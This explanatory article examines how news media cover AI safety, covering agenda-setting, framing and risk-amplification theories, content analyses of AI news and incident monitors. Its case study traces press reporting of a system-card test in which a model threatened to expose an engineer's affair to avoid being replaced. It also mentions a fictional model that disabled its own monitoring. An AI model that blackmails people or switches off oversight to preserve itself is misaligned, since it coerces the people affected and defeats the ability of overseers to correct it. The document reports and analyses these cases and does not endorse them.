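# Media coverage of AI safety: how reporting on lab incidents and executive interviews affects perceptions of risk

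## How news about AI risk is made and how it could change minds

Media coverage of AI safety is reporting by newspapers, broadcasters and online outlets on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and on attempts to reduce them. Much of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. The dangers range from fraud and hacking to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe. Hardly anyone outside these companies sees their work first-hand, so most people learn about it from journalists. Scholars of communication and of risk have studied this reliance on journalists for more than fifty years, mostly in relation to elections, nuclear plants and chemicals, and most of the terms used to discuss AI coverage come from their theories.

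### Where the stories come from

News about AI risk comes in roughly four kinds, which differ in who starts them. The most familiar is a failure in the world, such as a chatbot giving a user dangerous advice or an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) damaging somebody else's system. People the company does not control, such as a victim, a lawyer or a regulator, can start this kind of story, although the company often holds the records that explain what happened. The second kind, a laboratory test result, starts with the company or with outside evaluators it has given access to. They put a model in a contrived situation, observe that it deceives its testers or evades a safeguard, and publish the finding, often in a system card, the document a company issues with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The term "lab incident" covers both failures and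 surprising test results.

Insider warnings come from current or former employees, who may resign publicly, sign a letter or give documents to a reporter. In an executive interview, the company gives a journalist access in exchange for attention.

These kinds of stories overlap. An employee may leak a test result, and an interviewer may press a chief executive about a failure. It still matters who starts a story, because they usually choose when it comes out and are the first to describe what happened. For test results and interviews, that is normally the company whose product is in question.

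### Four theories of influence

Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of news coverage has on which issues people consider important. Editors have limited space, so they cover only some events and give prominence to a few. According to McCombs in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, the cues that signal prominence include being the lead story, front-page placement and a large headline. Readers take prominence as a sign of importance, and after enough repetition, the issues covered most are the ones that come to mind when someone asks them what matters. Suppose that a fictional company, Halden, reports that its new model switched off its own monitoring during a test, and newspapers keep the story on the front page for a week. The theory predicts that more readers will name AI as an important national problem, but it doesn't predict that they will consider AI more dangerous.

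For the founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate in the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked the voters what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. During the same weeks, they coded the political content of the town's nine main newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts. The emphasis the media gave the main issues correlated with the importance voters gave them, at 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones.

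Those figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they cover few issues (one breakdown lists five) and compare voters as a group with the media as a group. They do not link what any one person read to what that person thought. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations did not prove the effect, but they also tested whether voters mainly noticed news about their own candidate. If so, voters' priorities should have matched that news most closely. In 18 of 24 comparisons, they were closer to the news as a whole. Researchers later extended the theory from the prominence of issues to the prominence of the issues' attributes, which brought it close to framing theory (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw 2004).

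*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing an event as selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient in a text, so as to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its moral character or its remedy. Writers use placement, repetition or familiar symbols to make the selected aspects easy to notice and remember. Readers seldom consider what the writer left out. Two reporters could describe the Halden test accurately and still frame it differently. One might present it as a fault that careful engineers caught before release, which suggests a need for more testing. The other might present it as a sign that the company was moving too fast for its own safeguards, which suggests a need for regulation.

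Entman's main evidence is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the certain option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When it was described as "400 people will die", 22% did. Both versions gave the same facts, which is rarely true in studies of real news. News coverage also limits which options are debated. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American coverage reported at length on the dispute between two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, war soon or sanctions with war probably later, while negotiation disappeared from the coverage. Similarly, a debate over whether Halden disclosed its test quickly enough could leave out whether it should have built the model.

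Sources supply some of the frames that reporters use. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy developed the concept of the information subsidy in his 1982 book *Beyond Agenda Setting*. In *Oral History of Oscar H. Gandy, Jr* (Pooley, 2024), he described it as an argument about both economics and inequality, since powerful actors pay for subsidies to extend the power they have. Reporting takes time and expertise. A source that supplies a press release, a briefing or an interview makes one story easier to report than others, so a reporter on a deadline is more likely to write that story and to keep the source's facts and wording. Halden, for example, might send out a two-page summary and offer an hour with its head of safety. To dispute the summary, a critic would first have to do the unpaid work of reading a 200-page system card.

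The best measurements of how closely news stories follow their source material come from health science. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 534 press releases from leading journals with the papers behind them and with 582 resulting news stories. When a release overstated a causal claim, 80% of the stories did too, compared with 26% when it did not. In a larger sample that included university releases, the odds that a story carried a caveat were more than nine times higher when the release had one, and releases with caveats did not get less coverage. The study is correlational and covers only stories based on press releases.

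*Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* reports that an Indianapolis station kept fewer than a quarter of the news releases and similar material it received over four weeks in 1987 after an initial selection, and that staff kept material from business and government least often. A frontier AI company in 2026 is more newsworthy than most of those businesses were, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that journalists print whatever they receive. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) goes further and treats the news as a check on companies' own risk assessments, because journalists are structurally independent of the companies. However, journalists still depend on the companies for the raw material when they report on laboratory tests.

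The last of the four theories covers what happens after publication. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why some hazards that experts judge minor cause great public concern, while well-documented dangers such as indoor radon or driving without a seat belt cause little. In this theory, an event gives off signals, and "stations" such as scientists, agencies, news media, activists and groups of friends pass on some, drop others and add interpretations. People then decide what the event means and act on it, and their actions have further effects, which can start the process again. Kasperson and colleagues expected more amplification where information is plentiful, disputed, dramatic or rich in symbols. One of their examples of further effects is the fall of over 25% in worldwide consumption of Vacherin Mont d'Or after Switzerland recalled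 and burned 200 tons of the contaminated cheese. The fall also affected French producers, who had at first celebrated their Swiss rivals' trouble.

People tend to react more strongly to an event that seems to warn of worse to come. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because the public thinks it understands trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that worse may follow. Kasperson and colleagues counted officials' resignations "in conscience" among the events with a strong signal, since the public may conclude that managers are hiding something. They also listed a regulator's statement that a contaminant poses only a very low risk, because people may hear indifference in it. So if a Halden researcher resigned over the monitoring test, reporters might link her to earlier departures, a legislator might call a hearing, and a rival's customers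 might postpone their orders, even if no new fact about the model had emerged. The theory is better at describing such a chain afterwards than at predicting one. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling" framework, and Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, still called it a conceptual framework 24 years later.

### Alarm and reassurance

Kasperson and colleagues rejected the idea that amplification means exaggeration. They denied that a "true" risk can be set against a socially "distorted" one, although they used expert assessments as their point of comparison. For AI, even that comparison is unreliable, because specialists disagree widely about existential risk.

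It is fairer to define "alarming" and "reassuring" only by the direction in which coverage would move a reader's judgment. Coverage is alarming to the extent that it would lead a reader new to the event to judge the danger greater, nearer or less under control, and reassuring to the extent that it would do the opposite. A report that a dam is cracking rightly alarms people, and a report that engineers have repaired it reassures them whether or not it is correct. Judging whether a story's effect is justified takes evidence about the event as well as the text.

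### Reasons to expect strong effects, and weak ones

The first argument that news coverage strongly affects perceptions of AI risk is that people depend on it for information. McCombs and Shaw argued that voters had almost no way to follow a presidential campaign except through the media. People have even less direct contact with AI laboratories, which don't hold rallies as candidates do. Allaham and colleagues similarly argue that coverage matters most for new technologies with which ordinary citizens have little personal experience. Alarm may also persist after a report is corrected. Kasperson and colleagues cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

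However, readers have already seen films about robots and hold views about technology companies. Entman argued that salience comes from the interaction between a text and the ideas a reader already holds, so finding a frame in an article does not show that it influenced anybody. His example is a person with strong convictions about civil liberties, who might reject compulsory AIDS testing even when a pollster presents it purely as a matter of public health.

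Audiences also pay limited attention. McCombs and Shaw quote an older finding that on any subject "many 'hear' but few 'listen'". Among the voters they interviewed who had a high interest in politics, 36% of the 25 who spoke about their most important issue in strongly emotional terms recalled reading about it in a newspaper in the past day, compared with 58% of the 12 who spoke more calmly. These groups are tiny, but the result suggests that people who already feel strongly about AI may be among the hardest to reach with news about it.

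*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that because people can try language models themselves, their own experience probably changes how much public discussion shapes their views. The direction is unclear, since direct experience of a hazard can reassure people, as driving does, or alarm them, as a flood does. Using a chatbot also gives people experience only of the product. Someone whose chatbot reliably plans dinners has learned about its usefulness, not about whether a newer model evades monitoring at Halden, though she may well generalise from one to the other.

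### Four things that "perception of risk" can mean

Researchers and reporters use "perceptions of risk" to mean at least four different things. Worry is how concerned people say they are when a pollster asks. Estimated probability is the chance they give to a stated outcome, such as a catastrophe within 50 years. Salience is how important the issue is to them compared with other issues, and pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the country's main problems without offering a list. Policy preference is what they want done about the risk.

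Technical analysts usually define a risk as probability multiplied by harm, but Kasperson and colleagues point out that most people also consider whether a risk is voluntary, familiar and within their control. A person can therefore become more worried without thinking a catastrophe is more likely, perhaps because she has learned that nobody asked for her consent.

In a hypothetical poll taken before the week of Halden headlines, 65% of respondents say AI worries them, the median respondent puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, 2% name AI as a top national problem, and 70% want compulsory safety tests. When the poll is repeated after that week, 8% name AI as a top problem and the other figures have not changed. A reporter could truthfully write that concern about AI had quadrupled, or that it had not changed. Agenda-setting theory would predict this pattern, though worry and support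 for testing had limited room to rise anyway. Framing could produce a different pattern. If most stories blamed a lack of regulation, support for compulsory tests might rise to 78% while the share naming AI as a top problem stayed at 2%, because readers had accepted the remedy without coming to care much about the issue.

### Separating an event from its coverage

When opinion shifts after a lab incident, people may be responding to the incident itself or to how journalists reported it. Nearly everyone who knows about the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, learned about it from the news, so a poll taken a week later would measure the combined effect of the incident and its coverage.

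McCombs and Shaw faced a version of this problem, the objection that voters and media were responding to the same events. They replied that voters could not observe the events without the media. This shows that coverage was necessary, but not that editors' choices made a difference, because a press that reported every event in proportion to its gravity would produce the same correlation. If nobody had reported the Halden test, the public would have gone on believing whatever it believed before. But a before-and-after poll cannot separate the effect of the coverage from that of the event. That requires a harder comparison, between what people came to believe and what they would have believed if journalists had reported the same test at half the length or under a calmer headline.

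Journalists also don't choose what to cover at random. *Social amplification of risk*, an analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that amplification substantially shapes an event's social and economic impact, but also varies systematically with the characteristics of the risk. If grave or strange incidents attract the most coverage, we can learn little about the effect of coverage from finding that people worry most about the most-covered incidents.

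Researchers can partly separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the event itself. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign people to read different accounts of the same event, though participants read for only a few minutes and because they were told to. Researchers can also compare the audiences of outlets that covered the same event differently, but people choose their outlets. Laboratory tests can help a little, since a company may publish a result months after obtaining it, and public opinion cannot have responded to the test in the meantime. This delay separates the test from its disclosure, but not the disclosure from how it was framed. In an executive interview, the event and its coverage are almost the same thing, because the event is little more than a person talking to a reporter.

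## What content analyses of AI news have found

Content analysis can partly answer whether coverage of AI leans towards alarm or reassurance. Researchers systematically code a sample of news items for features such as tone, topic and quoted sources. They have done this many times for AI news since the late 2010s, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Some researchers find that the press repeats the industry's promises, while others find that it deflates them. Much of the disagreement comes from which articles they chose and what they counted.

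### How researchers code the news

Researchers choose outlets and dates, search an archive for terms such as "artificial intelligence", then remove duplicates and articles that mention AI only in passing. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, kept only articles that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. That left 208 articles, with 100 from *The Wall Street Journal*, 60 from *The New York Times* and 48 from *The Washington Post*. All appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

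The researchers then write a codebook, a list of questions to answer about every article, with rules for hard cases. Vicsek and colleagues used 40 variables, such as whether benefits or costs dominated and whom the article cited. They counted a harm whether the article presented it as certain or merely possible, unless the article called it unlikely, so a warning about what AI might do one day counted the same as a report of damage already done.

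To check that the codebook is clear, several people code the same articles independently and compare their answers. Some of their answers will match by chance, so researchers usually report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders label 100 articles, and each finds half of them positive and half negative. If they had labelled at random, they would have disagreed on about 50. If they actually disagree on 10, alpha is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8, which most researchers accept as good. The three graduate students who coded for Vicsek and colleagues generally scored above 0.8. A high alpha means that coders apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are the right ones.

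Larger studies can include tens of thousands of articles, too many to code by hand, so researchers code a sample themselves and use a language model to label the rest. They first test the model against the hand-coded sample, measuring recall (the share of items in a category that the model finds), precision (the share of its labels that are correct), and the F1 score, which combines the two.

For their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarise the harms reported in each article and sort them into categories. Two of the researchers had also sorted 1,060 of these summaries, with high agreement (alpha = 0.97). GPT-4o's average F1 score against their labels was only 0.60. Many of its errors were defensible, because one harm can fit several categories, but it put 14.6% of the summaries in a category that did not fit. The researchers therefore reported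 only the six of their 12 broad categories that had a recall of at least 0.7. They left out system and operational failures, the category closest to lab incidents.

### Tone and sources in three American newspapers

Vicsek and colleagues concluded that the elite American press was cautious about AI in the year they studied. They based this on how articles used the language of hype, by which they meant talk of revolutions, breakthroughs and enormous potential. Most articles contained none, and where it appeared, it was often confined to a sentence or two connected to someone with a stake in the product. Their separate figures on tone look slightly more positive, with benefits dominating in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%.

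Disappointment with AI was more common. It was the main subject of some articles, and featured in their headlines, including a *Times* piece on IBM's Watson, once promoted as a revolution in computing. The most common drawback, mentioned in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. About 90% of the articles focused on the present, and most of those that compared the present with the future predicted improvement.

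The average also combines newspapers that differed widely. Benefits dominated in 58% of the *Journal*'s articles and costs in 27%, compared with 29% and 50% at the *Post* and 38% and 43% at the *Times*. The *Journal* supplied nearly half the sample, so its articles determine the overall result. In the other two papers combined, costs dominated in 46% of articles and benefits in 34%. Despite its emphasis on benefits, the *Journal* did not use more hype language than its competitors, and it ran several articles attacking AI hype.

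Tone varied even more with who was quoted. Vicsek and colleagues separated sources with a stake in the AI product under discussion from other sources. The first group included vendors and company developers, as well as university researchers who were building the product.

| Who the article cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
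| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The theory of information subsidies predicts this gap, but the gap is weaker evidence for the theory than its size suggests. A reporter writing about a new tool that works will naturally call the people who made it, while a reporter writing about a tool that discriminates may find that its makers don't return calls. In both cases, the subject of the story could determine the sources as well as the tone. Vicsek and colleagues did not compare articles about the same product on the same day, which would have been a better test.

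Some evidence also suggests that reporters can resist their sources. When *Times* articles quoted only people with a stake, 38% of them still stressed costs, because the journalists added their own criticism. At the *Journal*, the figure was 7%. These percentages come from only 52 articles across three newspapers, so a few stories could change them substantially.

Articles that cited other kinds of sources had a darker tone. Drawbacks dominated in 56% of the 32 articles that cited a former company employee, in 63% of the 35 that cited a politician or official, and in seven of the eight that cited an activist. Current company or business people appeared in 155 of the 208 articles, far more than any of these other groups.

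A story's tone is a poor guide to whom it blames. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) coded articles about generative AI in the *Times* and the *Journal* for who had caused its ethical problems and who should solve them. The newspapers attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals, and wrote mostly about social and economic effects. In Entman's terms, this frame implies a remedy, which is to change how society organises the technology rather than ask users to be more careful. It doesn't specify whether governments or AI companies should make that change.

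### Why some studies find hype and others caution

The view that journalists hype AI comes largely from older research. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which Nielsen wrote when he was director of the Reuters Institute at Oxford, summarises that research. In 2018 an institute team led by J. Scott Brennen and including Nielsen found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did. A Canadian team reported that the country's press covered AI more as business news than as science and included very few critical voices. Saba Rebecca Brause and her colleagues reviewed 30 published studies and found that most described "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

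These findings conflict less with those of Vicsek and colleagues than the labels "hype" and "caution" suggest. Brennen's team measured what prompted an article, and an article prompted by a product launch can still be very critical of the product. The finding that benefits dominated in 46% of articles would also be consistent with the results Brause reviewed.

Findings also depend on the year studied. In the three American newspapers, the number of articles about AI peaked in 2019, declined, and then surged in 2023 after ChatGPT's launch. Vicsek and colleagues studied a year during the decline, when several heavily advertised systems had disappointed. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study from the University of Málaga, examines 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers between June 2022 and May 2023. The papers ran 273 headlines about AI in the six months before ChatGPT's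 launch and 1,409 in the six months after. Negative sentiment rose by 59% and positive sentiment fell by 26%.

The Málaga researchers also built an index of "AI anxiety", their term for the sense that AI is an alien force, independent of the people who make it. The index combined nine features of each headline, drawn from a longer list that included AI as the subject of the sentence, words about the future and question marks. It rose by 11% overall, but the result depends on which papers are sampled, because it rose by 61% in regional newspapers such as the *Manchester Evening News* and fell by 7% in national ones such as *Le Monde*. The index is also rough, because its components are not very consistent with one another (their reliability score was 0.587, and many researchers want at least 0.7).

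Editors write headlines to win clicks, and the articles underneath may be much more sober, so people who only skim headlines could get a different idea of how the press talks about AI than people who finish the articles. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) examined the full text of 18,032 articles published from 2022 to 2024 by 15 English-language outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. The dominant theme everywhere was what the study calls techno-capitalist. Risk and ethics were a secondary theme in Europe and North America, as were education and industry in Asia. A closer analysis of the 1,631 articles that centred on language models found that 45.5% presented the model as something that acts, but only 8.8% attributed human-like thinking to it, and none attributed feelings.

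Researchers disagree about what counts as hype. Vicsek and colleagues define it as extravagantly positive expectations combined with a rise in coverage. Others include extravagant fear, since a prediction that AI will wipe out humanity also assumes that the technology will become immensely powerful. Vicsek and colleagues would code an article built around that prediction as stressing costs, while a researcher using the broader definition would call the same article hype.

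Some coverage doesn't fit on a scale from positive to negative. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people discuss AI, Fast and Horvitz analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits in fields such as healthcare. In a single average, these trends would have offset each other.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit proposed replacing the idea of hype with "mediated technological drama". They examined coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. They found that the coverage showed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over a technology that seemed certain to arrive, though its course was uncertain. All three papers commonly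 compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change. Such coverage can alarm readers about AI while reassuring its makers that nobody will stop them. Magalhães argues that by treating AI as inevitable, journalists "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech". This is plausible, but the articles alone cannot establish what effects the coverage had.

### How much coverage concerns existential risk

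Very little AI news coverage discussed large-scale risks from AI, at least until late 2024. Vicsek and colleagues found that only a few of their 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned mass unemployment. Terms such as "superintelligence" were almost absent, and the articles that used them tended to do so critically.

The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues gives the best estimate for the period after ChatGPT. They collected 42,853 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, and GPT-4o found at least one negative impact of AI in 16,312 of them. The percentages below are shares of those articles, and an article could count in several categories.

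| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a negative impact |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as lost jobs and political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance on AI) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as abusive images) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential share works out at about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of everything collected. The category was fairly broad and included loss of control leading to war or cyber conflict as well as extinction. The figure is approximate, given GPT-4o's error rate, but it would have to be far too low to support the complaint Nielsen reports from technologists that the press is obsessed with "killer robots".

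The share was somewhat higher in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% in each, and higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). A companion paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covered six countries and compared American outlets by political leaning. It found negative impacts in 12,385 of 31,252 articles. It used a simpler scheme of seven risk categories, which GPT-4o applied much more accurately, with an average F1 score of 0.90.

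One of the seven categories covers the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. It accounted for 20.0% of the American articles that reported a negative impact, the second-highest share among the six countries after Israel's 21.4%. The category ranges from chatbots with weak safeguards to AI that wipes out humankind. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about systems that were unreliable or easy to trick, while right-leaning ones wrote about dangerous capabilities and extinction. Neither of the two schemes has a separate category for lab incidents, so the share of coverage devoted to them is unknown.

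Malicious use of AI appeared in 43% of the right-leaning outlets' articles and 36% of the left-leaning outlets' articles. The malicious actor was often a government making AI "woke" in the right-leaning outlets, and the far right spreading propaganda in the left-leaning ones. Their readers would therefore disagree about who misuses AI.

Both papers report that right-leaning outlets give more attention to extinction, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the same team drew both samples from the same archive over the same months. Both samples also lean towards free news, because paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from retrieving most of the articles they had identified. The outlets most likely to be missing are those like the elite subscription newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied.

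### Counting incidents from press reports

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news for cases in which AI caused harm or could have. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events, and language models then pick out the AI incidents and hazards. An incident is an event in which AI led to actual harm, such as injury, property damage or a breach of rights, while a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. A test in which a model evades its safeguards without causing harm could at most be a hazard.

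The models classify about 1,000 AI events a day. The OECD gives two figures for how many of these are incidents or hazards, around 10 and around 30, or roughly 1% to 3% of AI events in the news. The OECD says their share of all AI news has been falling, even though they seem to be attracting more attention. This is possible if AI news as a whole is growing faster.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It compares each theme's share of the coverage over time and finds that some themes were rising, some were declining, and some came and went. A theme's share can fall even while the number of reports about it grows.

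Such figures cannot show whether journalists have covered AI incidents fairly, because the incidents counted are the ones journalists covered. If the fictional company Halden had ten monitoring failures in a year and newspapers reported one, the monitor would contain only that one, and the coverage would look complete. The OECD acknowledges that its entries probably represent only a subset of all incidents and hazards, and it plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and direct submissions. Those would help, since they could include incidents that journalists did not report.

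The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, has the same difficulty. Its staff have written that news reports are one of the main ways the public learns of incidents, and that political bias, conflicts of interest and guesses about what readers want, among other things, could affect which incidents become news. TIME reported that incidents involving malicious use of AI, especially scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Misuse has very probably increased, since the tools have become far better and cheaper since then. But the count would also rise if newspapers assigned more reporters to AI, or if editors became more willing to run a story about a fraud because it involved a deepfake.

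Allaham and colleagues took some of the search terms for their six-country study from 2,724 articles attached to incidents in the AI Incident Database, so earlier news helped determine which later news they found. The OECD's list of incidents and hazards can also include warnings about events that haven't happened. One entry, dated 1 December 2026, is titled "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI" and concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A reporter who cites the growing number of incidents and hazards as a sign of danger is therefore partly citing other reporters' interest in predictions.

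### Articles and their readers

These studies all describe texts, so they cannot show who read an article, whether it changed anyone's mind (a question for experiments), or how prominent it was. Allaham and colleagues' percentages give equal weight to a front-page investigation and a short item at the bottom of a website. Yet prominence is central to agenda-setting theory, and one widely shared story about extinction could reach more people than a hundred articles about privacy.

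A subject's share of AI articles also differs from its share of all news. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that AI articles made up only 0.9% of *The New York Times*'s output. If existential risk appeared in 3% of those articles, a reader who opened *Times* articles at random would find it in about one of every 3,700. This is only an illustration, because the 3% comes from a different sample, but it shows how people who follow AI can be familiar with a subject that other readers almost never see.

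The samples are also old for a fast-moving subject. Those of Vicsek and colleagues, the Málaga researchers, and Magalhães and Smit end between June 2022 and September 2023, and those of Allaham and colleagues and of Nguyen and Wischnewski end in 2024. All of them predate the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and the insider warnings that September. Of the articles about language models that Nguyen and Wischnewski examined, 82.5% mentioned ChatGPT and 2.5% mentioned Claude, Anthropic's competing model. Journalists in those years wrote mostly about one consumer product and had much less reason than they do now to report on what models did inside the companies that built them.

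## From company document to headline

Content analysis begins with finished articles. Researchers can also trace a single story back to its source document and compare the wording at each stage. This shows what reporters kept and dropped, though only for a few prominent stories, which may not be typical.

### The steps from announcement to article

The company first chooses when to publish. Anthropic released its system card for Claude Opus 4 alongside the model in May 2025, so reporters covering the launch had the product claims and the safety findings at the same time. In September 2026, it announced that Claude agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses. Deutscher (2026) had reported on the lab behind the finding five days earlier, in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*. Two rounds of coverage are usually better for a company than one, but the dates alone don't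 show that Anthropic planned this.

Companies in many industries also brief selected reporters before publication under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing until a set time. An embargo gives reporters time to read a long document and call outside experts, and it lets the company decide who gets that time. Readers rarely learn whether a story was embargoed. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gave a detailed account on the evening of the announcement. The timing could reflect early access, or Constantin could have worked quickly from the company's blog post and preprint, which she cited.

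Other kinds of access are easier to see. In February, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's partnerships with two research institutes, using what it called "exclusive interviews". In June, a senior writer from the health news outlet STAT moderated an on-stage conversation with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a company event. Research & Development World covered the event but was still sceptical, writing that Anthropic was positioning itself to look like a drug developer to potential customers when it was not really one.

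Once the document is public, a news agency such as Reuters or the Associated Press may write a wire story, which other outlets republish, sometimes under their own headlines. Many more outlets write their own versions, working from the document or from one another's articles. Corrections to the document or the articles sometimes follow.

### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model included, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether a model showed signs of acting against its developers' intentions. Subsection 4.1.1.2, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, described a blackmail test. Testers asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider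 the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs in one version of the test.

Anthropic noted that it had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the model had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Belshaw's *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read* quotes the card's broader assessment that extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. According to the card, the model nearly always described these actions openly, and they did not appear to reflect how it behaved in ordinary situations. "Rare" describes the model's behaviour in general, so it is compatible with the 84% rate in a scenario designed to produce the threat.

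The headlines reported the blackmail without mentioning that it happened in a test. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reads like a description of how the product normally works. So does Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it*, whose first sentence adds that the model "isn't afraid to use" its ability to blackmail. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* also changed the victim from an engineer in a made-up company to the people who built the model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) was a little more cautious because it described a capability, but it didn't mention a test either.

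All four outlets left out of their headlines that the scenario or the emails were fictional, and explained it only further down. They could have said so earlier in a few words. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* also omits this from its headline, but its first sentence refers to "simulated blackmail behavior" in a "fictional scenario". Fortune (2025) put "in a fictional test" in the summary at the top of its 23 May story.

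The BBC's story shows how far down the page each qualification came.

| Detail from the system card | Where the BBC reported it |
|---|---|
| The model attempted blackmail | Headline and first paragraph |
| This happened during testing | First paragraph |
| Such responses were rare and hard to elicit | Fourth paragraph |
| The company in the test was fictional | Ninth paragraph |
| Testers told the model to consider its goals | 11th paragraph |
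| The model could only blackmail or accept replacement | 13th paragraph |
| With more options, it preferred ethical ones | 14th paragraph |
| It nearly always described its extreme actions openly | Not reported |

Readers who finished the article would have had a fair idea of the test, but those who read only the headline or the first three paragraphs would not have learned that the scenario was artificial. The article included the caveats, as Sumner and colleagues' work on press releases would suggest, but put most of them low on the page. Editors have an obvious reason to put the threat first. Nielsen cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented that some AI journalism tends to follow the newsroom rule "if it bleeds, it leads".

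Anthropic had given the new model its Level 3 safety rating, the first time it had used that level. Axios explained that the rating was largely about the model's potential to help people produce nuclear and biological weapons, and then described the blackmail. Readers who missed that explanation might conclude that Anthropic gave the rating because of the blackmail, which had little to do with it.

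It is hard to tell who copied from whom. The BBC and Fox Business both wrote "resorts to blackmail" in their headlines. Ynetnews and Fortune both wrote that Anthropic had "embedded" the model in an invented company, and both added that earlier versions had followed dangerous instructions and that the company had since addressed the problem. These similarities suggest that one outlet rewrote another's story, or that both used a third outlet's, but two reporters summarising the same document could also have written similar sentences.

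Later changes did little to alter the first impression. News Sniffer, a website that records edits to news stories, has two versions of the BBC article from 14 days apart. They have the same headline and differ by one sentence, about Anthropic's view that its concerns did not amount to a major new risk. Anthropic also revised its system card. The changelog in a later version lists an added footnote and some formatting fixes in July 2025, then a correction in September to wrong figures for a coding test. It does not mention the blackmail test. A company can therefore correct its figures openly, months after the coverage, without giving journalists a reason to return to the story.

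In June 2025, Anthropic published similar tests of models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. In its coverage of these tests, Fortune (2025) called the original experiment "highly engineered" and explained that it left the model "only two real options". This was a better description than most readers had seen a month earlier, in May.

The story drew attention to Anthropic's launch, which came two days after Google had shown off new AI features. It also made the product sound formidable and may have given Anthropic a reputation for publishing unflattering results about its own product. But it risked frightening customers and giving lawmakers a vivid example to use against the company. These are guesses about incentives. The test appears deep in a document of about 120 pages, which suggests that Anthropic did not write the card around it, but anyone at the company could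 have predicted that reporters would find the word "blackmail".

### Claude and the enzyme

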